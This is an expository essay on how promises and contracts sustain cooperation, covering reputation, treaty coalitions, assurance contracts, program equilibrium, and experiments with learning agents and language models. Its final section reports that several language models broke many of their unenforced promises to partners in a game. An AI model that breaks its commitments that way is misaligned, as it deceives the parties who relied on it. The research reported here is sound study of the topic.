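An enforceable contract doesn't require anyone to hand anything over in advance, but the signer must be able to pay and a court must be willing to enforce the terms. Schelling lists price agreements between firms and no-strike pledges by unions among the promises that may lack this backing. The recipient of a promise can also waive it. If two firms promise each other to take precautions that mainly protect the public, both may later want to drop them, and the public may have no right to object.

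A party that breaks its word may damage its reputation and lose future partners. If it stands to lose cooperation worth 3, that prospect deters a breach that gains 1, provided the chance of discovery is above one in three. Schelling noted that others must know both what the party promised and what it did. Reputation also fails to deter a breach that gains more than all the future cooperation at stake is worth. A party that gained 5 and lost cooperation worth 3 would still come out ahead, even if everyone found out.

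Dividing a large exchange into small ones can help. In Schelling's example, two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives first risks the full amount, but if they take turns giving small sums, neither ever risks more than one instalment.

Political leaders can also stake their standing with their own public. They then face audience costs, which, like the penalty in the agreement game, arise only if they fail to follow through. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) contrasts these with sinking costs, such as the expense of mobilizing troops, which a leader pays whether or not he follows through. Many real signals combine the two. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) points out that mobilization costs money in any case and also improves the chance of winning a war. In its model, leaders can sometimes bluff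 successfully, unlike in models where a signal only sinks costs or only ties the leader's hands.

An audience will not penalize a broken promise if it does not notice or does not mind. Schelling adds that ambiguous terms such as "productivity" can leave a party's supporters unable to tell whether the party complied. The historical evidence for audience costs is also weak. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Quek cites, studied a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that audience costs were crucial in any of them.

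**Emotions.** The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that feelings such as guilt can make a person keep a promise against their narrow interest. Guilt can do this even when no one else would find out, because cheats know what they have done. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse, who edited *Evolution and the Capacity for Commitment* (2001), also saw emotions as a way to make promises believable without outside enforcement.

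Guilt about breaking promises can make a person's pledge persuasive only if the partner can see that the person feels it. Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman (2010), in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk*, show that cooperation can be an equilibrium even in a single encounter if talking reveals the players' strategies with certainty. People read each other far less reliably than that, and those who can fake sincerity have a reason to do so. Goodman (2023), in *The problem of opportunity*, models such people as imitating cooperative preferences and defecting once they have fooled a partner. Guilt is also a poor guarantee of an organization's promise, because the people who made the promise may have left by the time it becomes hard to keep.

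### When circumstances change

The more firmly a party binds itself, the more it loses if keeping the promise stops making sense. Suppose that helping always gives the partner 4 points, and that the helper loses 1 point nine times in ten and 10 points the rest of the time. If both players always help, each averages 4 − 1.9 = 2.1 points. If they excuse each other whenever the helper would lose 10, each averages 0.9 × (4 − 1) = 2.7, so both would prefer an agreement with that exception.

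But if only the player who has to help knows the cost, that player can claim the exception every time. Schelling warned that visible loopholes make a threat less credible, and the same applies to a promise. He also saw that when the limits are vague, both sides may find it convenient to decide that nobody has crossed them. In 1950, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not set baseline amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had raised or lowered any country's aid.

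Defenders of escape clauses can reply that a well-drafted exception lets a party in real difficulty stop cooperating without breaking its word. The example supports this reply if an outsider can verify that the cost is high. It does not support an exception that the pledger can invoke freely on its own judgement, because a false claim of hardship is then a way to cheat, and the 1/q condition applies to it. For the exceptions in AI developers' safety policies, the question is therefore whether outsiders can verify the grounds for invoking them.

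A fee can make an exception work even when nobody can verify the cost of helping. If a player may openly decline to help by paying the partner 2, the player will help when helping costs 1 and pay the fee when it costs 10. Each player still averages 2.7, because the fees they pay and receive cancel out. But the fee must be lower than the expected penalty for cheating in secret, or a player facing the high cost will cheat instead of paying. If others detect only one secret breach in ten, the penalty must exceed 20.

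## What if those who refuse to sign still benefit?

Proposers in the two-player game could refuse to play with an honest non-signer. In the five-player public goods game, four signers can deprive the fifth player of the benefit only by contributing nothing, which leaves all five with 0. A country that stays out of a climate treaty is in the fifth player's position, and an AI developer that stays out of a joint safety pledge may be too.

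### How many players will sign

Suppose players first decide whether to sign, and the signers then do whatever is best for them as a group. Economists call such an agreement internally stable if no signer would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. The next table applies both tests to the five-player game.

| Signers | Each signer gets | A signer who left would get | Each outsider gets | An outsider who joined would get |
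|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2.4 | – | – |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

A lone signer would lose 0.4 by contributing, so it contributes nothing. Two signers gain 0.2 each, and neither leaves, because the other would then stop contributing. A third signer would get 0.8 by staying and 1.2 by leaving, since the other two would still gain by contributing. The only stable agreement therefore has two signers. They get 0.2 each and the three outsiders get 1.2 each, for a total of 4, compared with 10 if all five contributed. Any two players could form this agreement, but each would rather be an outsider, so even two may not sign.

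In this game, the number of signers is the smallest whole number greater than the group size divided by the multiplier. If the pot doubled instead of tripling, three players would sign and the group would gain 3 out of a possible 5. When the pot triples, cooperation is more valuable but only two players sign, and the unrealized gain grows from 2 to 6. If the pot tripled in a group of 100, 34 players would sign and each signer would gain only 0.02.

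Models of environmental treaties are usually even less encouraging. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models treaties between countries, which no outside authority can enforce. In one model, countries decide whether to join. In another, they interact repeatedly and can punish each other only in ways they would not later agree to cancel. In both, treaties achieved little when many countries shared the resource. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews later models, in which each country chooses how much to emit and is harmed by total emissions. Without extra incentives, typically only two or three countries join. Agreements can be larger when countries differ, but one reviewed study found that this happens only if the members include countries that contribute little, so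 emissions hardly fall.

These results depend on what a signer expects the others to do after it leaves. If the whole agreement would collapse, as some models assume, a signer in a group of five would fall from 2 to 0 by leaving, so all five would stay. Signers who think several steps ahead fall somewhere in between. If one of four signers left, it would briefly get 1.8, but a group of three is unstable, so another would leave and the first would end up with 1.2. That is less than the 1.4 it had, so four farsighted signers might hold together, and the group would get 8 out of a possible 10. Five would not hold together, because the first to leave would get 2.4 instead of 2, and the other four would have reason to stay.

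*Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (Dixit and Olson, 1997) makes a similar argument against the Coase theorem, which holds that people who can make enforceable agreements without transaction costs will reach an efficient outcome. In the paper's model, people first decide whether to take part, and only those who do can bargain. The results ranged from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and even very small transaction costs disrupted the efficient outcome.

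The five-player game shows how a small cost can do this. Attending the negotiations gains a player at most 0.2, and only if exactly one other player attends. If two or more others attend, a player is 0.4 better off staying away and letting them contribute. If attending costs 0.25, each player is better off staying away whatever the others do, so the group forgoes a gain of 10 to avoid total costs of 1.25.

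This problem does not arise with only two players, because if one refuses to sign, there is no agreement to benefit from. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen found that bargaining between two players was efficient whether or not participation was voluntary. When there were more than two players and participation was voluntary, every consistent equilibrium was inefficient in some situations.

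### Calling off the project or restricting outsiders

If signers refuse to go ahead unless all five sign, the last player gets 2 by signing and 0 by refusing, and so will sign. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts tested this rule in *Avoiding or Restricting Defectors in Public Goods Games?* (2014), using an evolving population with the same four rival strategies as in the two-player game. Proposers share the set-up cost and any penalties that false signers pay, and they call off the project if anyone in the group declines.

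Write r for the multiplier, N for the group size and H for the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which reflects how proposers split the set-up cost in groups with one proposer, two proposers and so on. With each contribution equal to 1, proposers risk-dominate all three uncooperative strategies if

- ε < (r − 1)/H, to beat second-order free-riders, and
- δ > (N − r + Hε)/(NH − 1), to beat false signers.

In the five-player game H is about 2.28, so the set-up cost must be below 0.88. At a set-up cost of 0.25, the penalty must exceed about 0.25. A signer who weighed the payoffs would still cheat at that penalty, because withholding the contribution saves 0.4. But cheating would not tend to spread by imitation, because a lone proposer among four false signers collects all four penalties. Honest non-signers are much easier for proposers to beat, and would have the advantage only if the set-up cost exceeded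 10. With a set-up cost of 0.25 and a penalty of 2, the population spent 64 per cent of the time with proposers.

But calling off the project is wasteful, because one refusal deprives four willing players of 1.4 each. Han and colleagues compared calling it off with going ahead and restricting what outsiders receive. The signers pay an extra restriction cost, and each outsider gets only a fraction ψ (psi) of what a signer gets from the pot. The next table assumes that every signer is a proposer, the set-up cost is 0.25, the restriction cost is 0.5 and ψ is 0.25.

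| Signers | Each signer ends with | Each outsider ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.95 | – |
| 4 | 1.64 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.32 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.38 |

Signing is now better than staying out as soon as one other player has signed. Leaving the full five-player agreement would cut a member's payoff from 1.95 to 0.71, so the agreement is stable. Signers also do better on the risk-dominance test, with a total payoff of about 5.5, compared with about 2.3 for honest non-signers. In the simulations, proposers who restricted outsiders this tightly prevailed 70 per cent of the time, slightly more often than those who called off the project. When outsiders kept half of a signer's share, proposers prevailed 36 per cent of the time and honest non-signers prevailed half the time.

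Which approach does better depends on how tight the restriction is and how much it costs. Under the condition Han and colleagues derive, excluding outsiders completely is better than calling off the project if exclusion costs less than about 3.3 per group. Limiting outsiders to a quarter of a signer's share is better only if it costs less than about 1. If outsiders still get more than about 43 per cent of a signer's share, calling off the project is better even when restriction costs nothing.

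Restriction has a greater advantage in larger groups. With ten players, the quarter-share restriction is worthwhile up to a cost of about 1.8, because more signers can share that cost. Refusing to go ahead works less well in a large group, which is more likely to include someone who declines to sign. Han and colleagues also suggest that technology will lower the cost of restriction, so it could eventually become the better choice where it is not today.

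The model gives signers whatever outsiders lose, which is one reason for caution. The pot of 12 from four contributors is always paid out in full, so cutting the outsider's share raises everyone else's. This fits shared food or a fishery, where one person's consumption leaves less for others, but it fits a stable climate less well, because signers would gain nothing directly if an outsider enjoyed less of it. Public goods are also, by definition, hard to withhold from anyone, so signers would usually have to restrict something else that outsiders want, such as trade. Han and colleagues note that outsiders may find ways around trade restrictions.

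### How many signatures to wait for

When signers cannot restrict outsiders, they can still choose a rule between going ahead with anyone and insisting on everyone. In *Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts gave each proposer a minimum number of signers, including itself, below which it would not contribute. The risk-dominance totals for the five-player game, before subtracting any set-up cost, are:

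| Signers required | Proposers' total | Honest non-signers' total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 |

Requiring only one signer has no effect, so the totals are 4 and 6, as in the game without agreements. Requiring three makes the totals equal, so any set-up cost gives honest non-signers the advantage. Proposers therefore have to require at least four.

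With a set-up cost of 0.25, proposers in the simulations did best by requiring four signers. This lets one player free-ride and do better than everyone else, but it also means that one refusal no longer stops the project. Proposers needed to require more signers when the multiplier was lower or the agreement cost more to set up. The size of the penalty had almost no effect on the best number of signers to require.

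Signers may also discover later that others are cheating and have to decide whether to continue. Han and colleagues found that in agreements lasting fewer than about ten rounds, proposers could carry on with fewer contributors than they had required at the start. In agreements of more than about 40 rounds, they had to require as many as at the start. This is because ending an agreement early forfeits the remaining rounds, but carrying on lets false signers keep exploiting the others, and they gain more from this over many rounds.

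Treaties use similar rules. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed at least 55 ratifications to enter into force, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed 11. A convention to protect the North-East Atlantic needed ratification by every negotiating party.

A minimum number of signers works only if the signers keep to it. Proposers in these simulations follow their rule automatically, but real signers might reconsider. If the rule requires four signers and only three come forward, the three would still gain 0.8 each by going ahead, and a player who expects them to do that has no reason to become the fourth. A pledge that takes effect only at a set number of signers would bind them to the minimum.

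### Joining and complying

Fining people who break an agreement makes signers more likely to comply, but it gives nobody a reason to sign. Han (2021), in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, studied signing and compliance together in a two-player dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. An institution has a fixed budget per player to reward signers who cooperate or fine signers who defect. If both players sign, they split a participation cost.

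With a budget of 2, signing and cooperating is risk-dominant for participation costs up to 6 if the institution pays rewards, but only up to 2 if it imposes fines. Two signers who cooperate are never fined, so each gets 1 minus half the participation cost. At a cost of 2, that payoff is zero, so they gain nothing by signing. A reward of 2 raises the payoff to 3 minus half the cost, which stays positive until the cost reaches 6.

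Han also let the institution spend part of its budget on rewarding everyone willing to sign, even if their partner declines. Suppose it spends a quarter of its budget this way and the rest on fines. Each willing player receives 0.5, which, by the model's payoffs, doubles the participation cost that agreements can bear, from 2 to 4. The rest of the budget funds a fine of 1.5, above the 1 needed to beat false signers. If the institution spent more than half its budget on rewarding willingness to sign, the fine would fall below 1 and false signers would spread. In Han's simulations, rewarding participation raised cooperation in most settings, and it helped more when the rest of the budget went to fines rather than other rewards.

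The comparison between rewards and fines assumes that both cost the institution the same for a given effect. But when everyone complies, an institution that uses rewards has to pay everyone, while one that uses fines has no one to fine. Han acknowledges that this could make rewards more expensive.

The two-player model is also limited because outsiders in it gain nothing from an agreement they decline. In the five-player game, a player who joins four others gives up 0.4, so a reward would have to exceed that to bring everyone in. Five such rewards would total just over 2, well below the group's gain of 10. But if the signers paid for the rewards themselves, they would only be passing money among themselves. The money has to come at least partly from people who have not signed, and a voluntary agreement gives no one the power to tax them.

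In *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives*, Flores and Han (2024) restored the benefit to non-signers. They simulated 10,000 players on a grid, who played in groups of five with their neighbours and occasionally copied one of them. An agreement took effect only if enough of the group signed, and the institution could then reward or fine the signers.

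Fines increased cooperation most when the agreement needed four or five signers. When it needed only one, fines made no difference, because the defectors who survived had never signed. A high requirement favoured players who signed, including defectors, who could then be fined. Rewards worked about equally well at any requirement. So fines can deal with free-riders if the rules make staying out unattractive. But when fines were weak, a moderate requirement was better at maintaining some cooperation.

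### Benefits reserved for members

If a group cannot exclude non-members from the shared good, it can offer members another benefit that non-members don't get. The best-known proposal of this kind is the climate club, which the economist William Nordhaus set out in 2015. Members would adopt a common minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on imports from non-members, which would make staying out costly.

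In the five-player game, all five players would sign if staying out reduced a player's payoff by more than 0.4. For example, if a tariff reduced an outsider's payoff by 0.5, an outsider facing four members would get 1.9 and could get 2 by joining. A charge for leaving the agreement has a more limited effect, because it would not affect a player who never joined. Grabisch and colleagues found that such a charge can make the stable coalition larger, and in the five-player game a charge above 0.4 would keep existing members from leaving.

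A small club would find it harder to attract members, because being shut out of a small market does less harm. Suppose instead that each member's tariff lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.15. With four members, the outsider loses 0.6 and does better by joining. With two members, it loses only 0.3 and gets 0.9 by staying out, compared with 0.8 by joining. Two countries could therefore charge tariffs indefinitely without attracting a third.

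The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual evidence that trade measures can get countries to join a treaty. It barred members from trading ozone-depleting substances with countries outside the treaty, and every member of the United Nations eventually ratified it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for industrialized countries but had no trade measures against those that stayed out. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Canada ratified it but later withdrew. A country that exceeded its limit was supposed to make up the excess, plus 30 per cent, in the next period, but it could avoid this by not accepting a limit for that period. Barrett (1999) saw both problems as resembling a prisoner's dilemma in their basic form, so the treaties' different designs are a natural explanation for their different results.

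The Montreal Protocol also differed from climate agreements in ways other than its trade ban. Substitutes for the main ozone-depleting chemicals were fairly cheap, and a thinner ozone layer threatened rich countries with more skin cancer, so some had reason to act even if others did not. The treaty also gained a fund that helped poorer countries pay for the change. Cutting greenhouse gases affects far more of the economy, and much of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations. With all these differences, nobody can tell how much of Montreal's success was due to the trade ban.

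Adding a trade ban to Kyoto might not have been enough either. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett argued that Kyoto's emission limits were too generous, and that tightening them would not help unless a new treaty enforced both participation and compliance. A treaty needs to enforce both because a country that expects strict enforcement of the limits has more reason to stay out, and one that faces a tariff for staying out may sign without intending to comply.

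Barrett considered trade restrictions a possible remedy but warned that powerful ones may lack credibility and legitimacy. Outsiders may doubt that members will impose a tariff, since it would also raise prices for the members themselves. Outsiders may also retaliate, or object that countries that did little to cause the problem should not be penalized for refusing terms that others wrote. Barrett recommended splitting the problem into separate but linked agreements, including some on individual gases, so that each could have suitable enforcement.

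Supporters of clubs can answer that a benefit reserved for members needs no such threat if members gain by excluding outsiders. Even then, some countries may prefer to wait. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) examines goods that a group can withhold from non-members and finds cases in which bargaining still leads to an inefficient result. In these cases, some parties do better by letting others pay to create the good and then negotiating for access. Once a club has built something that costs little to share, it gains by admitting a latecomer for almost any fee, so those who expect a low fee have little reason to help build it.

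## Can a pledge that binds only if others join do better?

A conditional pledge takes effect only if specified other parties make it too. Suppose each player in the five-player public goods game can sign a promise to contribute that becomes binding once all five have signed. If anyone refuses, the promise is void, and we assume for now that nobody contributes.

| A player's own payoff | The other four all sign | At least one other refuses |
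|---|---|---|
| Player signs | 2 | 0 |
| Player refuses | 0 | 0 |

This kind of pledge includes the rule that the project is called off unless everyone signs. A player who refuses to join four signers then gets 0 instead of 2.4. Signing can never leave a player worse off, because the pledge requires nothing of the signers if anyone refuses. A safety pledge by AI developers could take the same form.

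### When the others would go ahead anyway

Like any minimum number of signers, the condition works only if the other players keep to it when one refuses to join. If the fifth player refuses and the pledge becomes void, the other four could still gain 1.4 each from a new agreement among themselves. If the fifth player expects this, it has reason to refuse.

If the chance that the four walk away is just over one in six, signing is the fifth player's better choice. Let p be the chance that they go ahead without the fifth. Refusing then yields 2.4p on average, which is more than the 2 from signing only if p is above five-sixths. But once the fifth player has refused, each of the four would lose 1.4 by walking away and gain nothing in this game. A group that expects to bargain again might still do it for the sake of its reputation.

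Otherwise the four need to bind themselves beforehand, for example with a penalty of more than 1.4 each for joining any smaller agreement. It is hard to see who would collect it, because after a refusal the four would want to cancel the penalty, and so would the fifth player, who gets 2.4 if the four contribute. The four would have to owe it to an outsider whom all five players together could not buy off, even though the smaller agreement is worth 8 to the five in total. Schelling's house buyer had the same problem, because the seller could pay the third party to cancel the buyer's bet.

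### Paying people to sign

Even if the signers would walk away, they may never sign in the first place. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) gives the example of a town that must build a dike before a flood. A resident who works on the dike while the others stay at home loses 100. If the others build it, he gets 900 by helping and 950 by staying at home. He therefore has two reasons not to help: the fear of wasted effort and the temptation to free-ride.

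Under an assurance contract, the mayor announces that work will start only if enough people come forward, which removes the fear of labouring on a dike that will never be finished. To also remove the temptation to leave the work to others, the mayor has to make the start depend on everyone coming forward. Everyone helping is then an equilibrium, meaning that no one can gain by changing only their own choice. Tabarrok credits this result to Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) and to Bagnoli and Lipman (1989).

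Nobody helping is also an equilibrium, and it becomes a greater risk if signing slightly reduces a player's payoff. Suppose the reduction is 0.1 in the five-player game. A player who thinks all four others will sign with probability q expects to gain 2q − 0.1 by signing, so she signs only if q is above 5 per cent. If the others decide independently, each must be more than 47 per cent likely to sign. In a group of 100 with the same multiplier, that threshold rises to 97 per cent. A player who doubts that the others are this likely to sign won't sign, so anyone else who doubted that everyone would sign turns out to be right.

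Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract gets round this by paying people who sign if the threshold is missed. Suppose an organizer promises each signer 0.3 if fewer than five players sign:

| A player's own payoff | The other four all sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Player signs | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Player refuses | 0 | 0 |

Signing is now better whatever the others do, so a pessimist signs as well. If all five sign, the organizer pays nothing.

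Tabarrok's organizer is an entrepreneur who hopes to make a profit. Kling's *High Fixed Costs and Public Goods* quotes Tabarrok's example of a good that is worth $100 to each of ten people and costs $800 to produce. Suppose the entrepreneur asks each person for $90 and promises each signer $5 if anyone refuses. If everyone signs, each person gains $10 and the entrepreneur makes $100. If anyone refuses, those who signed gain $5 each. In the model, a single entrepreneur would charge each person almost $100, but Tabarrok expects competition to push the price down towards $80.

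The main objection to thresholds still applies with the bonus. If nine people sign and one refuses, the entrepreneur could offer the nine the good for $89 each, and each would gain $11. A person who expects this second offer can refuse the first and get the good for free, which is worth $100 to him, compared with $10 for signing. The contract therefore works only if the entrepreneur can't make a second offer, which Tabarrok's model assumes by ending the game when the contract fails. With a threshold of nine, one person would free-ride, but the good would always be produced, because anyone who expected the contract to fail would sign to collect the bonus.

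These calculations also assume that the organizer knows what the good is worth to each person. Tabarrok works out a case in which only the people themselves know this, and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a large group, the organizer does best by requiring half the people to sign, and the contract succeeds only about half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce. Under Tabarrok's formula, the organizer's expected profit is about 2 from a group of 100, to whom the good is worth 50 in total, and only about 20 from a group of 10,000, to whom it is worth 5,000. A post on the forum LessWrong, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, therefore argues that the contracts cannot raise much money unless the organizer can identify many people who value the good highly. However, Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus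 Explainer* (2026) that refund bonuses have worked in laboratory experiments.

### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can make walking away automatic. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. One possible program helps only if the other program is an exact copy of it. In the donation game, two players who submit this program get 3 each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program doesn't help, and the player who switched gets at most 0. Mutual help is therefore an equilibrium even though the players meet only once.

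The same idea works in the five-player game with a program that contributes only if all five programs are identical. If one player submits something different, the other four programs contribute nothing. Their owners might then prefer to contribute without the fifth, but they can't change their programs after submitting them.

Tennenholtz proves a more general result, which depends on the payoff each player could secure even if all the others tried to keep it as low as possible. Any outcome that gives everyone at least this payoff, and that the players can reach by choosing or randomizing separately, is the result of some program equilibrium. The proof uses a program that plays its part in the chosen outcome if all the programs match, and punishes any player whose program differs.

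The theorem assumes that every program can read the others in full, that each one reaches a decision, and that the computer runs them as written. Requiring exact copies is also fragile, since two programs that do the same thing but differ by one space would not cooperate. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that programs of this kind cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers.

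Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) point out that institutions can do something similar, as when one company reads another's bylaws. But a board can amend or ignore its bylaws, whereas a submitted program runs as written, so the comparison is weaker on the most important assumption here, that commitments will be carried out.

### Almost any outcome can be an equilibrium

People can make conditional commitments without computers, but these can be circular. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) avoids this by making each player's commitment respond to the other player's commitment instead of their final action.

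Their example is a divorcing couple who can each hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. With the payoffs of the donation game, two clients with flexible lawyers get 3 each. A client who switches to a tough lawyer gets 0, because the other lawyer then becomes aggressive too. Whichever lawyer the other client hires, a client does at least as well with a flexible lawyer as with a tough one.

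The theorem shows that, for every two-player game with a finite number of actions, there is a set of conditional commitments that can support, as an equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives both players at least their secure payoffs. Committing is voluntary, since each player can still play the original game. The result is similar to what game theorists call the "folk theorem" for players who meet repeatedly, so conditional commitments can in principle support cooperation without repeated play.

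The commitments in Kalai and colleagues' theorem can reach some outcomes that Tennenholtz's programs cannot. Suppose two people can each fight for a prize. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that person gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither fights, both get 0. Letting a coin decide who fights gives each an average of 5. Programs that randomize separately sometimes both fight or both give way, so if both players are to get the same average, it can be at most 3.125. In the theorem, each player's commitment includes a number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the two numbers' sum acts as the coin. As long as one player picks at random, the other cannot bias the result.

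The method extends to larger groups if the others can coordinate their punishment of a player who deviates. In the five-player game, the other four punish the deviator by contributing nothing. The theorem assumes that commitments carry out this punishment whatever the players then want, so it does not resolve the objection that the four would rather contribute anyway. Kalai and colleagues describe their commitments as mathematical constructs that may have no natural counterpart in real life. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to players who have private information and can also make what they reveal conditional.

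Both theorems establish what players could achieve, and the range of outcomes is wide. In the donation game, neither player helping is an equilibrium, since no one can gain by being the only one to offer a conditional commitment. Another equilibrium has one player always helping while the other helps one time in four. The first player then averages 0 and the second 3.75, and the first accepts this because refusing would also yield 0.

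The players therefore have to settle on one of many possible agreements. Kalai and colleagues compare them to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale happens only if both sign the same one. Without talking, they would probably pick different contracts. Non-binding talk can solve this part of the problem, as it did for the two colleagues choosing a restaurant, because the buyer and seller both want to sign the same contract even if they disagree about which is best.

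### Offers that need no consent

Letting players pay each other to cooperate does not always lead to an efficient outcome, even when everyone knows all the payoffs and making offers costs nothing. Jackson and Wilkie (2000) found this in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, which studied players who can make binding offers before the game to pay others depending on what everyone does.

A modified prisoner's dilemma shows what can go wrong. If both players cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets −1. Suppose Ann and Ben each offer the other 2.1 for cooperating. Both would then cooperate and get 2, since the payments cancel out.

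But Ann can gain by making a different offer. She promises to pay Ben 1.1 if he cooperates while she defects, and 4 if she cooperates. The second promise makes cooperating a bad choice for her, so Ben knows she will defect. His best reply is to cooperate, which leaves him with 0.1 instead of 0. Ann ends with 2.9, and their total falls from 4 to 3. In the donation game, this kind of offer gains her nothing, because she would have to pay at least 1 for Ben's help, leaving her with no more than the 3 she gets from mutual help.

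Ann's trick works because her offer binds her without Ben's consent. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that later researchers responded by requiring players to accept a contract before it takes effect. Ben could then reject Ann's new terms, which would leave her without the 2 she could have had from a fair contract.

### Contracts between learning agents

Researchers have tested contracts of this kind on artificial agents that learn by trial and error to increase their own rewards. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let one agent propose a contract that moves reward between agents depending on what they do. Any agent can veto it. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators lose 1 each, two defectors lose 2 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator loses nothing while the cooperator loses 3. Under a contract that makes a defector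 pay a cooperator 1.5, the payoffs become:

| A player's own payoff | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | −1 | −1.5 |
| Player defects | −1.5 | −2 |

Cooperating is now better by 0.5 in both columns. Both agents want the contract because they would otherwise defect and lose 2 each.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the available contracts are varied enough and agents can observe everything relevant, every equilibrium free of empty threats gives the group its highest possible total. This rules out the bad equilibria that remain in the folk theorems, but it relies on a single agent making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If more than one agent can propose, the guarantee no longer holds. A single proposer can also keep the whole gain, which in the donation game would mean taking all 6 and leaving its partner with 0.

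They trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games, with five runs of each. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest possible total reward at all three group sizes, while agents trained separately ended up defecting. In a harder game, agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, and a contract could transfer up to 0.2 in reward for each piece of waste removed. Contracts helped in this game too, although the larger groups needed a special training method. The researchers had designed each type of contract by hand, so the agents only had to choose an amount and decide whether to accept. No agent could break a contract, because the system transferred the reward automatically.

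*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tested a mechanism closer to the conditional pledge. Each agent proposes what it will do, sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit. If all commit, the system carries out the proposals. Otherwise, every agent acts freely. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, and to defect whenever the commitment failed. In the same test, agents using the contract method from Christoffersen and colleagues ended up defecting on each other, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the lack of contracts designed for the game.

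Zhu and colleagues also tried a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5 and groups of two, three, five and ten. Agents agreed on a joint plan more than 99 per cent of the time at every size. That is impressive for groups of ten, since every agent had to agree, but two features of the training helped. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma version, so the researchers penalized proposals that would leave any agent worse off than acting alone. The rules also prevented the remaining agents from forming a smaller agreement after a refusal. The experiment shows that agents can learn to accept an all-or-nothing pledge when a single refusal is certain to prevent any agreement.

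### Promises and contracts between language models

Language models can write their own terms, so they can be used to test whether agents can find a good contract as well as accept one. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on four social dilemmas: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and a price-setting game. They told each model to maximize its own points and paired it with every other model and with itself.

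Under the contract rule, each model proposed a set of payments between players, all of them voted, and the winning contract took effect only if every model accepted it. Under the mediator rule, the models chose a neutral program in the same way, and the program then acted for any model that delegated its decision. The program could cooperate if every model had delegated and defect otherwise, much like a conditional pledge. The table shows how much of the gain from full cooperation the models achieved. The last column shows the results when Tewolde and colleagues simulated users who gradually switch to the models that score best.

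| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with new partners each round | 23–32% | – |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Competition between models removed what little cooperation there was without an arrangement, but when contracts or a mediator were available, it removed the models that failed to use them well. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, sometimes recognized that delegating to the mediator was the best choice, then picked at random to stay unpredictable. Tewolde and colleagues prove that universal defection is still an equilibrium under all these arrangements, so to succeed the models had to find the better equilibrium. They usually did, and one well-designed proposal was often enough. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts would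 have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did.

Nobody could break those contracts. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared enforced contracts with promises that models were free to break. Two copies of the same model each had to cross a board of red and blue squares, and each started with chips of only one of those colours. A player could promise to pay for the other's later moves. The researchers tested six models on 80 boards.

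On average, models failed to keep 32 per cent of these promises, with rates ranging from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for the small model Qwen-3-30B. Some of these failures were not deliberate, because a player could run out of chips. Even so, the range means that the value of an unenforced promise depended almost entirely on which model made it. LLaMA Maverick broke 13 per cent of its promises and still reached 97 per cent of the best possible joint score without any contract.

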